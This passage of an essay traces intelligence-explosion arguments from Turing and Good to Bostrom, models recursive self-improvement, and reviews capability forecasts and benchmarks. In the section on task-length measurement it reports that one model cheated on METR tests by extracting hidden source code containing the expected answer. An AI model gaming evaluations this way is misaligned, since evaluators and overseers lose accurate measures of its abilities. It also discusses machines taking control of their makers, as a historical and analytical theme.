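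He had changed his mind about control, but nothing in Barrat's extract suggests that he had changed it about the explosion. The reason he gave was political, and it resembles Cade's 1966 argument that major nations would have to hand control to machines or be dominated by nations that already had.

### When growth speeds up

Whether Good's fourth step is correct depends on a number he did not estimate. Suppose, for simplicity, that machines do all the research and that doubling their ability doubles the amount they do each month.

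Let r be the number of times ability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. To double ability, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But the machines are now working twice as fast. The time needed therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 2, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as much work as the one before, but the machines work twice as fast, so they finish it in about 0.71 of the time. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work, so it lasts twice as long even at the higher speed. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

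| r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3 years and 4 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

With r at 2, an endless series of doublings takes only about 41 months in total, because the periods shrink so quickly. Ability would then be infinite, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. No real machine could get there, so the model must fail at some earlier point, and it would matter a great deal whether that happened after two doublings or after ten.

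If r were slightly above 1, progress would speed up gradually. At 1.2, the endless series of doublings takes about nine years, and most of the early doublings last nearly as long as the first. If r were below 1, progress would continue, but the machines' own improvements would not be enough to keep up the pace. People would have to keep adding chips, money or staff, as companies do now.

In the model, growth can speed up despite diminishing returns, a point that is often misunderstood. When r is 2, for example, each doubling is harder to achieve than the last, but the capacity to do research rises faster than the difficulty.

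### Waiting for experiments

In the model, research consists only of intellectual labour. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training AI systems, which occupies expensive chips for hours or months. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on thinking and programming and 20 on waiting for experiments. Machines that think ten times faster reduce the 80 days to 8, so the project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times faster. No increase in thinking speed can make the project more than five times faster, because the experiments still take 20 days.

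Computing power limits growth in another way. The artificial researchers run on chips, so a company with a fixed supply must divide it between researchers and experiments. It can order more, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that good researchers waste fewer experiments. They can test an idea on a small model, abandon failures early and choose the most informative tests. More efficient training methods also let them run more experiments on the same chips. These savings would lengthen the period of rapid growth, but an improvement in a small model sometimes disappears in a large one. If researchers can only test an idea properly at full scale, experiments become more expensive with each new generation of models.

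In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power, using data on spending and staff at four AI companies. Two reasonable models gave opposite answers. Labour replaced computing power easily in one, but hardly at all in the other, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. With data from so few companies, neither answer is secure, but the disagreement shows how much the result depends on whether small experiments are good enough.

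### Are ideas running out?

The singularity hypothesis is that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that this claim needs unusually strong evidence, which its supporters have not supplied. One of his main reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

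He draws on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues examined research on computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start.

These figures are less discouraging for an explosion than they sound. An eighteenfold increase is about four doublings of research effort, and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in the same four decades or so. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1. This estimate is too high, because the industry also spent huge sums on factories and equipment, and a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research. Still, Bloom's figures show that ideas can become much harder to find while r remains high. The same study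 implies an r well below 1 for the American economy as a whole.

Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest, steady gains, for example in chess ratings. But how large a gain looks depends on the scale, since a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much faster a machine would do research. This is a problem for both sides, because r in the model refers to research speed, and most of the available data measure something else.

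Chollet, who denies that any intelligence is truly general, raised a different objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He pointed out that science already improves itself, because scientists invent better instruments and computers that help them make further discoveries. The number of scientists has also grown enormously, yet he judges that scientific progress has been roughly steady. Like Turing, he thinks that a person's achievements depend largely on the surrounding civilisation.

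In science, the feedback loop is incomplete, because a better telescope helps astronomers but does not produce more of them. Machines that discovered a better way to train machines would, by contrast, directly enlarge the research workforce.

For much of history, the human loop may have been closer to complete. Better techniques produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, found that for most of human history the world's population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size, as such a loop would produce. The pattern ended in the twentieth century, when richer families had fewer children. Estimates of ancient populations are rough, however, and the acceleration took thousands of years. Kremer's findings make an accelerating loop more credible, but they don't support the idea that one could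 run its course in months.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried to estimate r for software directly. They put it at about 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish. At that value, each doubling in the model would take about 15% longer than the last. Their estimates for some other kinds of software were above 1, with wide margins of error.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before, and at the top it takes about 40% less time. They gave a probability of about 60% that fully automating the research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that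 it would compress more than ten.

These percentages depend heavily on judgements about what to include in the calculation. The underlying data also all come from years when companies increased their research staff and computing power together, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains. If computing power produced much of them, the true r for labour is lower than estimated.

### What AI now contributes to AI research

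AI already helps to improve AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each one, and the best become the starting point for further changes. The company reported that AlphaEvolve had made one important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so this is the kind of feedback Good expected, but doubling the speed of training would take about 70 successive gains of that size. AlphaEvolve also works only on problems where a program can score each attempt quickly, which rules out decisions such as which research question is worth a month of work.

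Even honest companies are poorly placed to judge how much faster AI makes them. In METR's study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

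The tools in that trial are now out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. In early 2026 METR reported signs of a speed-up in a later experiment, but it considered the results unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. The gap in the first trial between what the programmers believed and what METR measured is still a good reason to distrust impressions of speed.

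Anthropic has tried to measure the pace of AI development regularly instead of relying on impressions. In a September 2026 post, it reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. Anthropic produced the figure itself and acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. It had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

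Claude can do a large share of the company's work and still make it only modestly faster. If Claude's 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the company would need 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double its speed this way, it would have to automate half the work. Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, which adds to the gain, but checking its work takes time, which reduces the gain.

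By the same arithmetic, the absence of a doubling so far is weak evidence about the future. Automating half the work makes research twice as fast, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast, so most of the acceleration would come near the end. The calculation assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first and that no time is spent waiting for experiments. In practice, people will probably keep the hardest tasks longest, and waiting for experiments would limit the gain.

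## How the early ideas reached the present debate

In 1958 Good described machines taking over research, and Anthropic now measures how much of its research its own models lead. The resemblance does not show that anyone at Anthropic got the idea from Good. People today may have read an early text and cited it, learnt its ideas from someone who knew the author, or reached the same ideas independently and found the text only when looking for predecessors. An early writer shaped the debate in a strong sense only if later people got his ideas by reading him or from someone who knew him, so it matters who could have read what, and when.

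### Few people could read Turing's warnings

Histories of the subject often start with Turing. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), for example, is an account of AI existential safety, the effort to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. But most of what Turing wrote about intelligent machines was not published until long after his death in 1954. Copeland traces these texts in his notes to *The Essential Turing* (Turing, 2004).

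| Turing's text | Audience at the time | First printed |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on machine intelligence, about 1941 | Some fellow codebreakers | Never (lost) |
| Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, 1947 | London Mathematical Society | 1986 |
| *Intelligent Machinery*, 1948 | National Physical Laboratory | 1968 |
| *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, 1950 | Readers of the journal *Mind* | 1950 |
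| *A Heretical Theory*, about 1951 | Listeners to a BBC discussion programme | 1959, with errors |
| *Can Digital Computers Think?*, 1951 | BBC listeners, on two dates | Apparently 1999 |

The evidence for the wartime paper comes from Donald Michie, a codebreaker whom Copeland interviewed in 1995 and 1998, more than fifty years later. Copeland thinks the paper probably dealt with solving problems by machine and learning from experience, and nothing suggests that it discussed danger from machines.

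Even the printed versions can misdate a paper by a year, which matters when historians argue about who thought of something first. When *Intelligent Machinery* appeared for the second time, in 1969, the editors dated it to September 1947 and changed Turing's "8/7/48" to 8 August 1947. But in that passage Turing describes the memory of the Manchester machine "as actually working", and the machine did not work until June 1948.

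Turing's sentence about machines taking control has been in print since 1959, when his mother, Sara Turing, included *A Heretical Theory* in her biography of him. His radio remarks about machines superseding people were much harder to find for nearly half a century, except for those who had heard the broadcast or searched the archives. The 1950 paper, which was available immediately, lists Butler's *Erewhon* in its bibliography but does not forecast a takeover. Most readers in the 1950s would have known Turing for arguing that machines could think rather than for warning about them.

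Von Neumann's most suggestive remark, that the improvement of machines could become "explosive", comes from a 1949 lecture that wasn't published until 1966, several years after Good had used the word "explosion" in print. Good may have heard of the lecture, but he can't have read the published edition by then.

Wiener's warnings, by contrast, reached the public while he was alive to defend them. *Cybernetics* sold unexpectedly well in 1948, he wrote *The Human Use of Human Beings* for general readers, and his 1960 article in *Science* drew a rebuttal from Samuel within months. Only his 1949 essay for *The New York Times* went unpublished at the time. Wiener is therefore much more likely than Turing to have shaped public discussion of dangerous machines in the 1950s and early 1960s.

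### Conversations, and a program for draughts

Turing's ideas also spread through conversation. Good and Michie both worked with him at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Michie remembered Turing often talking about machines that would solve problems by searching through possible solutions, guided by rules of thumb. According to Copeland's edition of Turing, these conversations convinced Michie that the subject was worth pursuing, and he later founded an influential department of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. Turing's personal influence on Michie is well documented, but what he passed on was a research programme.

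It is less clear whether Good took his idea from Turing. He knew Turing's views on learning machines, but he gave his lecture on the "explosion" in December 1958, before *A Heretical Theory* was in print. If he took the idea from Turing, he must have got it from conversation, the radio or an unpublished text. Turing's surviving texts do not contain Good's argument. The closest is his 1947 lecture, which describes a machine that alters itself but does not suggest that each improvement would speed up the next. That step is central to Good's argument and seems to have been his own.

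Wiener met Turing at the National Physical Laboratory in the spring of 1947, and wrote in *Cybernetics* that they had discussed the fundamental ideas of the new science. Turing had given his warning about inexact instructions weeks earlier, and Wiener made a similar point with the monkey's paw two years later. No known record shows that they talked about this idea, and anyone who had programmed a computer, or thought about doing so, could have noticed on their own that it carried out instructions exactly as written.

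A better-documented connection involves a game. On the evening of 15 May 1951 Christopher Strachey, a schoolmaster at Harrow, heard Turing's radio talk and wrote to him at once, calling the talk "most stimulating". He was struck by Turing's remark that programming a machine to think would be much like teaching. The extract of the letter that Copeland prints is entirely about how a machine might learn a rule and does not mention the danger of machines surpassing people.

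Strachey had already started writing a program to play draughts. With Turing's encouragement, he got it working on the Manchester computer, and by the summer of 1952 it could play a complete game. He described it that year at a conference in North America. Samuel used its essentials in his own program at IBM and added learning in 1955. Samuel's program then became Wiener's main evidence that machines could go beyond their makers' understanding, so Turing contributed indirectly to Wiener's later warning by encouraging Strachey's work.

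### From Good to Russell

Citations are the firmest evidence of how the early ideas spread after 1965. Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity quotes Good's paragraph about the ultraintelligent machine, along with Ulam's recollection of von Neumann. Vinge thought that Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Good had mentioned the extermination of the human race in his 1958 lecture, so Vinge may have known only the 1965 paper.

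Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute now called MIRI in 2000, has written that he discovered the idea of the singularity as a teenager in a book of Vinge's stories. His 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* cites Good for the intelligence explosion. The ideas therefore passed from Good to Vinge to Yudkowsky through reading.

Bostrom's sources changed over time. In his 1998 paper on when superintelligence might arrive, he takes one of his main numbers, an estimate of the brain's computing power, from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he quotes Good's paragraph, introduces Good as the chief statistician of Turing's codebreaking team, and says Good may have been the first to set out the essentials. He also discusses Turing's 1950 proposal to build a child machine and educate it.

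Russell draws most fully on the early writers. The 2009 edition of the AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig discusses Good's ultraintelligent machine. *Human Compatible* adds Turing's 1951 remarks and Butler's novel, and gives a central place to Wiener's sentence about the purpose "which we really desire". In his own research, on machines that are uncertain about what people want, Russell tries to solve the problem in that sentence. But by then he had worked in AI for more than thirty years, so he may have reached the same worry in other ways and found that Wiener had stated it well.

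Some of the early texts entered the debate when their arguments were already part of it. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, posted the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) under his screen name. A reader, Wei Dai, doubted that it had been worth Muehlhauser's time. Muehlhauser replied that there had always been a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that was new to him, but he had not found one. He and his colleagues already had the arguments and were finding out who else had thought of them.

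He said he also did the work to learn how often people reach these conclusions independently. They seem to do so fairly often. In 1966, for example, both Cade and the novelist D. F. Jones, in *Colossus*, described rival powers building machines that end up in control. If the ideas come so easily, no single writer can have been indispensable, and the present debate might look much the same even if Turing's talks had been lost. The repetition is only weak evidence that the ideas are correct, because the people who had them lived through the same Cold War and had often read the same fiction.

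### Why the profession left the subject alone

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth College meeting that gave AI its name listed machine self-improvement among its topics. Yet Bostrom found that the field's pioneers mostly did not consider that their work might be risky.

Some AI researchers in the 1960s expected to succeed and were willing to imagine machines surpassing them, but did not treat this as a problem for their own work. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. He added that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, promised that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *Conceptions of the Social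 that Stand Behind Artificial Intelligence Decision Making* (Monberg, 2006) finds the same theme in the stories that supporters of AI liked to tell, in which machines supersede people as the next stage of progress.

One likely reason researchers said little about machines becoming too intelligent is that they still had to defend the claim that a computer could think at all. In *Thinking machines* (Miller, 1966), the psychologist George Miller complained that there were too many essays on minds and machines to count, and that their number had grown with the complexity of the machines. The historian Judith Grabiner later compared the controversy to those over Copernicus and Darwin in *Computers and the Nature of Man* (Grabiner, 1986), because it raised the question of whether people are themselves just thinking machines.

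By the 1980s researchers had a better reason not to discuss superintelligence. The field's promises had not come true, and in 1982 Minsky called AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. Researchers whose programs could barely handle a table of toy blocks could reasonably leave superintelligence to others, and talking about it would have reminded funders of the earlier boasts. This attitude lasted, and in 2009 a panel of the American association for AI research reported that its members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control.

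Minsky was an exception. In 1984 he wrote about the difficulty of giving machines safe goals, though in an afterword to Vinge's story "True Names". Apart from Samuel's exchange with Wiener, early researchers left few detailed replies to the argument. Their near silence is therefore poor evidence that experts had examined the danger and dismissed it.

In *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993), the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin argued that early press coverage gave people an exaggerated idea of what computers could do. Her title echoes a 1963 survey of about 3,000 Americans, in which Robert Lee of IBM found two largely separate attitudes. One was that computers are useful tools, and the other was that they are awesome thinking machines that make people feel inferior. Because the attitudes were largely separate, the same person could hold both, much as the newspapers of the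 1940s had printed both hopes and fears. The survey fits Martin's account, but it cannot show that the press caused the second attitude, because respondents had also grown up with robots in films and magazines.

### Bombs, novels and transhumanists

Other historians give the computing pioneers a smaller role. Beard and Bronson (2023) connect the study of existential risk to the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced in 1947 to show how close humanity was to destroying itself. On this view, people learned from nuclear weapons to think of extinction as something that technology could cause and policy could prevent, and only later added AI to the threats they considered.

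The language of the early texts gives this account some support. Turing's pile of uranium, von Neumann's "critical size" and Good's "explosion" all suggest a chain reaction, and von Neumann had worked on the atomic bomb. In those years a chain reaction was the obvious model for a process that feeds itself, which may explain why several people pictured a sudden threshold even though a long, gradual acceleration was just as possible.

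Science fiction was another source, and Beard and Torres (2024) say it still influences the study of existential risk. Right after his famous paragraph, Good remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and that the genre was sometimes worth taking seriously. He and Minsky both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a ship's computer kills most of its crew.

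The strongest rival account concerns transhumanism, the movement to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans far beyond present limits. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. By 2001 he was writing about "existential risks", including the risk that machine intelligence might prevent humanity from reaching a transhuman future. *Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes how he helped found the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and how his work helped inspire a similar centre at Cambridge seven years later. In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker also dates this kind of research from Bostrom, and finds that history plays no prominent role in it.

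The extropians, an optimistic group of transhumanists, started a mailing list in 1991. *AI Risk & Opportunity* credits it with hundreds of discussions of ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Subscribers agreed to keep the early messages private, which leaves a gap in the record for the period when historians would most like to know who persuaded whom.

The historian Apolline Taillandier has studied how transhumanism, a movement devoted to technology, became a source of warnings about it in "From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat", listed on the University of Cambridge's page *Apolline Taillandier*. Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues that effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, strategically turned transhumanist optimism into a concern with safety while still promoting the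 same technologies. Her argument better explains how the fear of AI gained money, jobs and a place in policy than where it came from, because Bostrom was writing about existential risks about ten years before effective altruism had its name.

Yudkowsky's career shows a simpler way the change could happen. His institute originally set out to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a few years he decided that a machine with the wrong aims would be a disaster, and he has since called his earlier view a serious mistake. His later view may be wrong, but he appears to have reached it because of an argument rather than a need for funds.

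Critics sometimes treat the transhumanist background as a reason to reject the conclusion. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* points out that the technical definition of existential risk covers more than extinction and is closely linked to transhumanism and related ideologies. This is a fair objection to counting a failure to become posthuman as a catastrophe, but it does not affect the claim that machines might kill everyone, which most people would regard as a catastrophe whatever they think of transhumanism. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) calls Bostrom's view of risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" and observes that his superintelligence does not revolt against its makers as fictional robots do. It is ruthless only because people stand in the way of its objectives, which makes it more like Wiener's bottle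 factory than Čapek's robots.

These accounts are compatible with the chain of citations because they mostly explain different things. Good supplied an argument, Vinge gave it a wider audience, and transhumanists discussed it when few professional researchers would. Bostrom and others then built institutions around it. The 1940s contributed through Good, who had learnt about thinking machines during his time with Turing. Much of what Turing and Wiener wrote about danger returned to the discussion later, mainly as support for people who were already worried.

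### Arguments without a timetable

The early writers passed down arguments about machines that surpass their makers, follow bad orders and build their own successors. These arguments could last for decades because they do not depend on any particular computer.

The early forecasts did not last as well as the arguments. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. Vinge included that sentence when he quoted Good in 1993, seven years before the century ended. Bostrom, quoting the same paper in 2014, gave the argument but left out the date. Turing's "next millennium" was too vague to confirm or refute within anyone's lifetime. Neither he nor Wiener tried to calculate how likely a disaster was.

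The early writers said even less about policy. Mountbatten wanted scientists to take part in planning, and Wiener told people to be sure of a machine's purpose before starting it, but neither said who should check or what should happen if a maker refused. Good came closest to a practical proposal. *AI Risk & Opportunity* records that in 1970 he called for an association to study the implications of ultraintelligent machines, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, twenty years before Yudkowsky's institute opened.

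## How soon superintelligence might come

Between 1950 and 1952, Turing predicted three times when machines would be able to pass for people, and his last date was at least fifty years later than his first. He had a different test in mind each time, so he had not necessarily become more pessimistic. Much of today's disagreement about dates also arises because people have different tests in mind.

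### Turing's three dates

In 1950 Turing wrote that in about fifty years a computer with a memory of a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. In his radio talk of May 1951, he thought it probable that by the end of the century people would find it extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. In another BBC broadcast in January 1952, Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance if no questions were barred. Turing agreed, and said "at least 100 years".

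The 1950 test is modest because a machine can pass even if interrogators do clearly better than the 50 percent they would get by guessing, and five minutes of typing leaves room for only a few questions. With no questions barred, someone like Newman could keep probing until he found a weakness. The 1951 forecast is harder to explain, since it sets a stricter test than the 1950 paper for the same date. Turing may have spoken more loosely on the radio.

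Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's game in its original three-party form, with five minutes for both conversations. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, interrogators chose it as the human 73% of the time. The interrogators were therefore right only 27% of the time, far below the 70% in Turing's 1950 forecast, which came true about 25 years late. The forecast came true slightly earlier by the easier test in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), where interrogators talked to one partner at a time and took GPT-4 for a person in 54% of conversations.

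Turing was nearly right about the hardware, since an ordinary home computer in 2000 had about a billion binary digits of working memory. But nobody could write the program then, and the programs that eventually passed his test were much larger than he allowed for. Meta's Llama 3.1, which interrogators chose as the human 56% of the time, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times the billion digits Turing allowed for.

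These results don't show whether his 1952 forecast was right, because the interrogators were ordinary volunteers with little time. They are also weak evidence about superintelligence. When GPT-4.5 wasn't told to play a character, interrogators chose it as the human only 36% of the time. The instruction doubled its score without making it more capable, which supports the remark in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) that the Turing test is also a test of deception.

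### Optimists and sceptics who missed

Turing's forecast did better than most of those that followed.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | A machine passes a five-minute test by about 2000 | Passed in 2024 or 2025 |
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | A computer is world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| 1965 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do by 1985 | Has not happened |
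| 1965 | Good | More likely than not, an ultraintelligent machine before 2001 | Did not happen |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of AI substantially solved within a generation | Did not happen |

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 forecasts that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters expected it in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they were writing, and the experts' dates were similar to everyone else's. This suggests that many people chose a date that felt comfortably far away instead of calculating one.

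Critics have sometimes exaggerated the early optimists' confidence. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* claims that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting assumed they could describe and simulate every feature of intelligence in one summer. The organisers' proposal promised only a significant advance on one or more of the problems involved.

Sceptics have also made wrong predictions. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat the best players, but it took only two. In January 2022 LeCun said that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object.

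This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of a date. It is much weaker evidence that superintelligence is far away, because Good's forecast would have failed whether the machine arrives in 2030 or in 2300. Today's forecasters also have several years of measurements, which Good and Simon lacked, although it is disputed whether they are measuring the right thing.

### Measuring progress by the length of a task

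The best-known measurements come from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to the models. They then fitted a curve to show how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

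A simple curve of this kind is

chance of success = h ÷ (h + t),

where t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A model with a horizon of 16 hours would complete 80% of four-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR fits the steepness of the curve to the data, so the real figures differ somewhat. The horizon measures difficulty and not endurance, since a model may take only a few minutes over a task that takes a person four hours.

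| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A few minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About an hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites a report in The Information. METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so the last step in the table is less certain than the earlier ones.

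In 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Faisal, it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year. *METR Time Horizons* had already reported growth at that rate early in 2026, and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning was that companies had recently multiplied their spending on reinforcement learning from a small base. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can easily increase that amount thirtyfold, but after that the amount can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November 2026, though the forecast extends through 2027.

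The longest horizons are the least reliable. Few of METR's original tasks took a person more than a day, so they could not measure the horizon of a model that could do nearly all of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented an update with much longer tasks. METR had to estimate how long people would take to complete these, and any error in the estimates directly affects the horizon.

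Models also cheat on tests. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) warned that its measurement depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. Counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have done the work without cheating, while counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do.

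Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people use the chart, which they often cite as a sign that models will soon replace large numbers of office workers. Most of the chart's tasks come from software, where a program can usually check the answer, so success at them may not carry over to work that requires judgement.

METR's update included some work of that kind. In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI for METR's own researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks matter to the question of when superintelligence might come, because a superintelligence must by definition be better than people at judging as well as at coding.

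### Exhausted tests and new ones

AI models soon did well on several tests designed to be hard. GPQA, a set of questions in biology, physics and chemistry, appeared in November 2023. GPT-4 answered 39% correctly, while people with or working towards doctorates in the relevant field answered 65%. Ten months later, OpenAI's o1 beat the experts the company had recruited for comparison.

AI systems took longer to make progress on ARC-AGI, Chollet's collection of puzzles with coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it used far more computing power. Anyone extrapolating from the first four years would have expected almost no progress in the fifth.

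Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions released in January 2025, may follow the same pattern. The best models scored below 10% when it was released. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.7% in September 2026, according to Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche*.

AI agents score poorly on GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. It gives them long tasks in realistic settings across 11 fields, with up to eight hours for each task. A finance task may require the agent to find what it needs among thousands of files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. Every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis thinks that safety filters lowered some scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, but that does not explain the zeros in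 law.

GDPx shows that today's agents cannot replace most professionals. It does not yet show that progress is slow, because there are no past scores to compare with the current ones. Models also scored low on GPQA, ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam at first.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Common Dreams described the claim as unverified. Later that month the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated it as settled, and reported that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (*AI #196*). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so mathematicians mainly have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. If the proof holds, a machine has helped solve a problem that mathematicians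 had failed to solve for more than 160 years. But computers can check answers more easily in mathematics than in any other field.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of these measures can show whether AI is improving quickly or slowly. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but a rise from 10% to 20% on a test may be a larger or smaller advance than a rise from 80% to 90%. The objection applies equally to claims that progress has stalled and claims that it is exponential. It matters less for practical questions, such as what share of a researcher's work a model can do without help.

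### Results from real work

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in March its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored a model's training, but in only 25% when they wrote code to run finished models.

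In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks have misled forecasters. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart suggest tasks more than thirty times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

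The same company's data look different at a lower success rate. By October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long. The length of the tasks they complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. Agents seem to be improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. This unreliability is a serious weakness in an employee who works alone, but it matters less in research, where people or other programs can check several attempts and keep the best.

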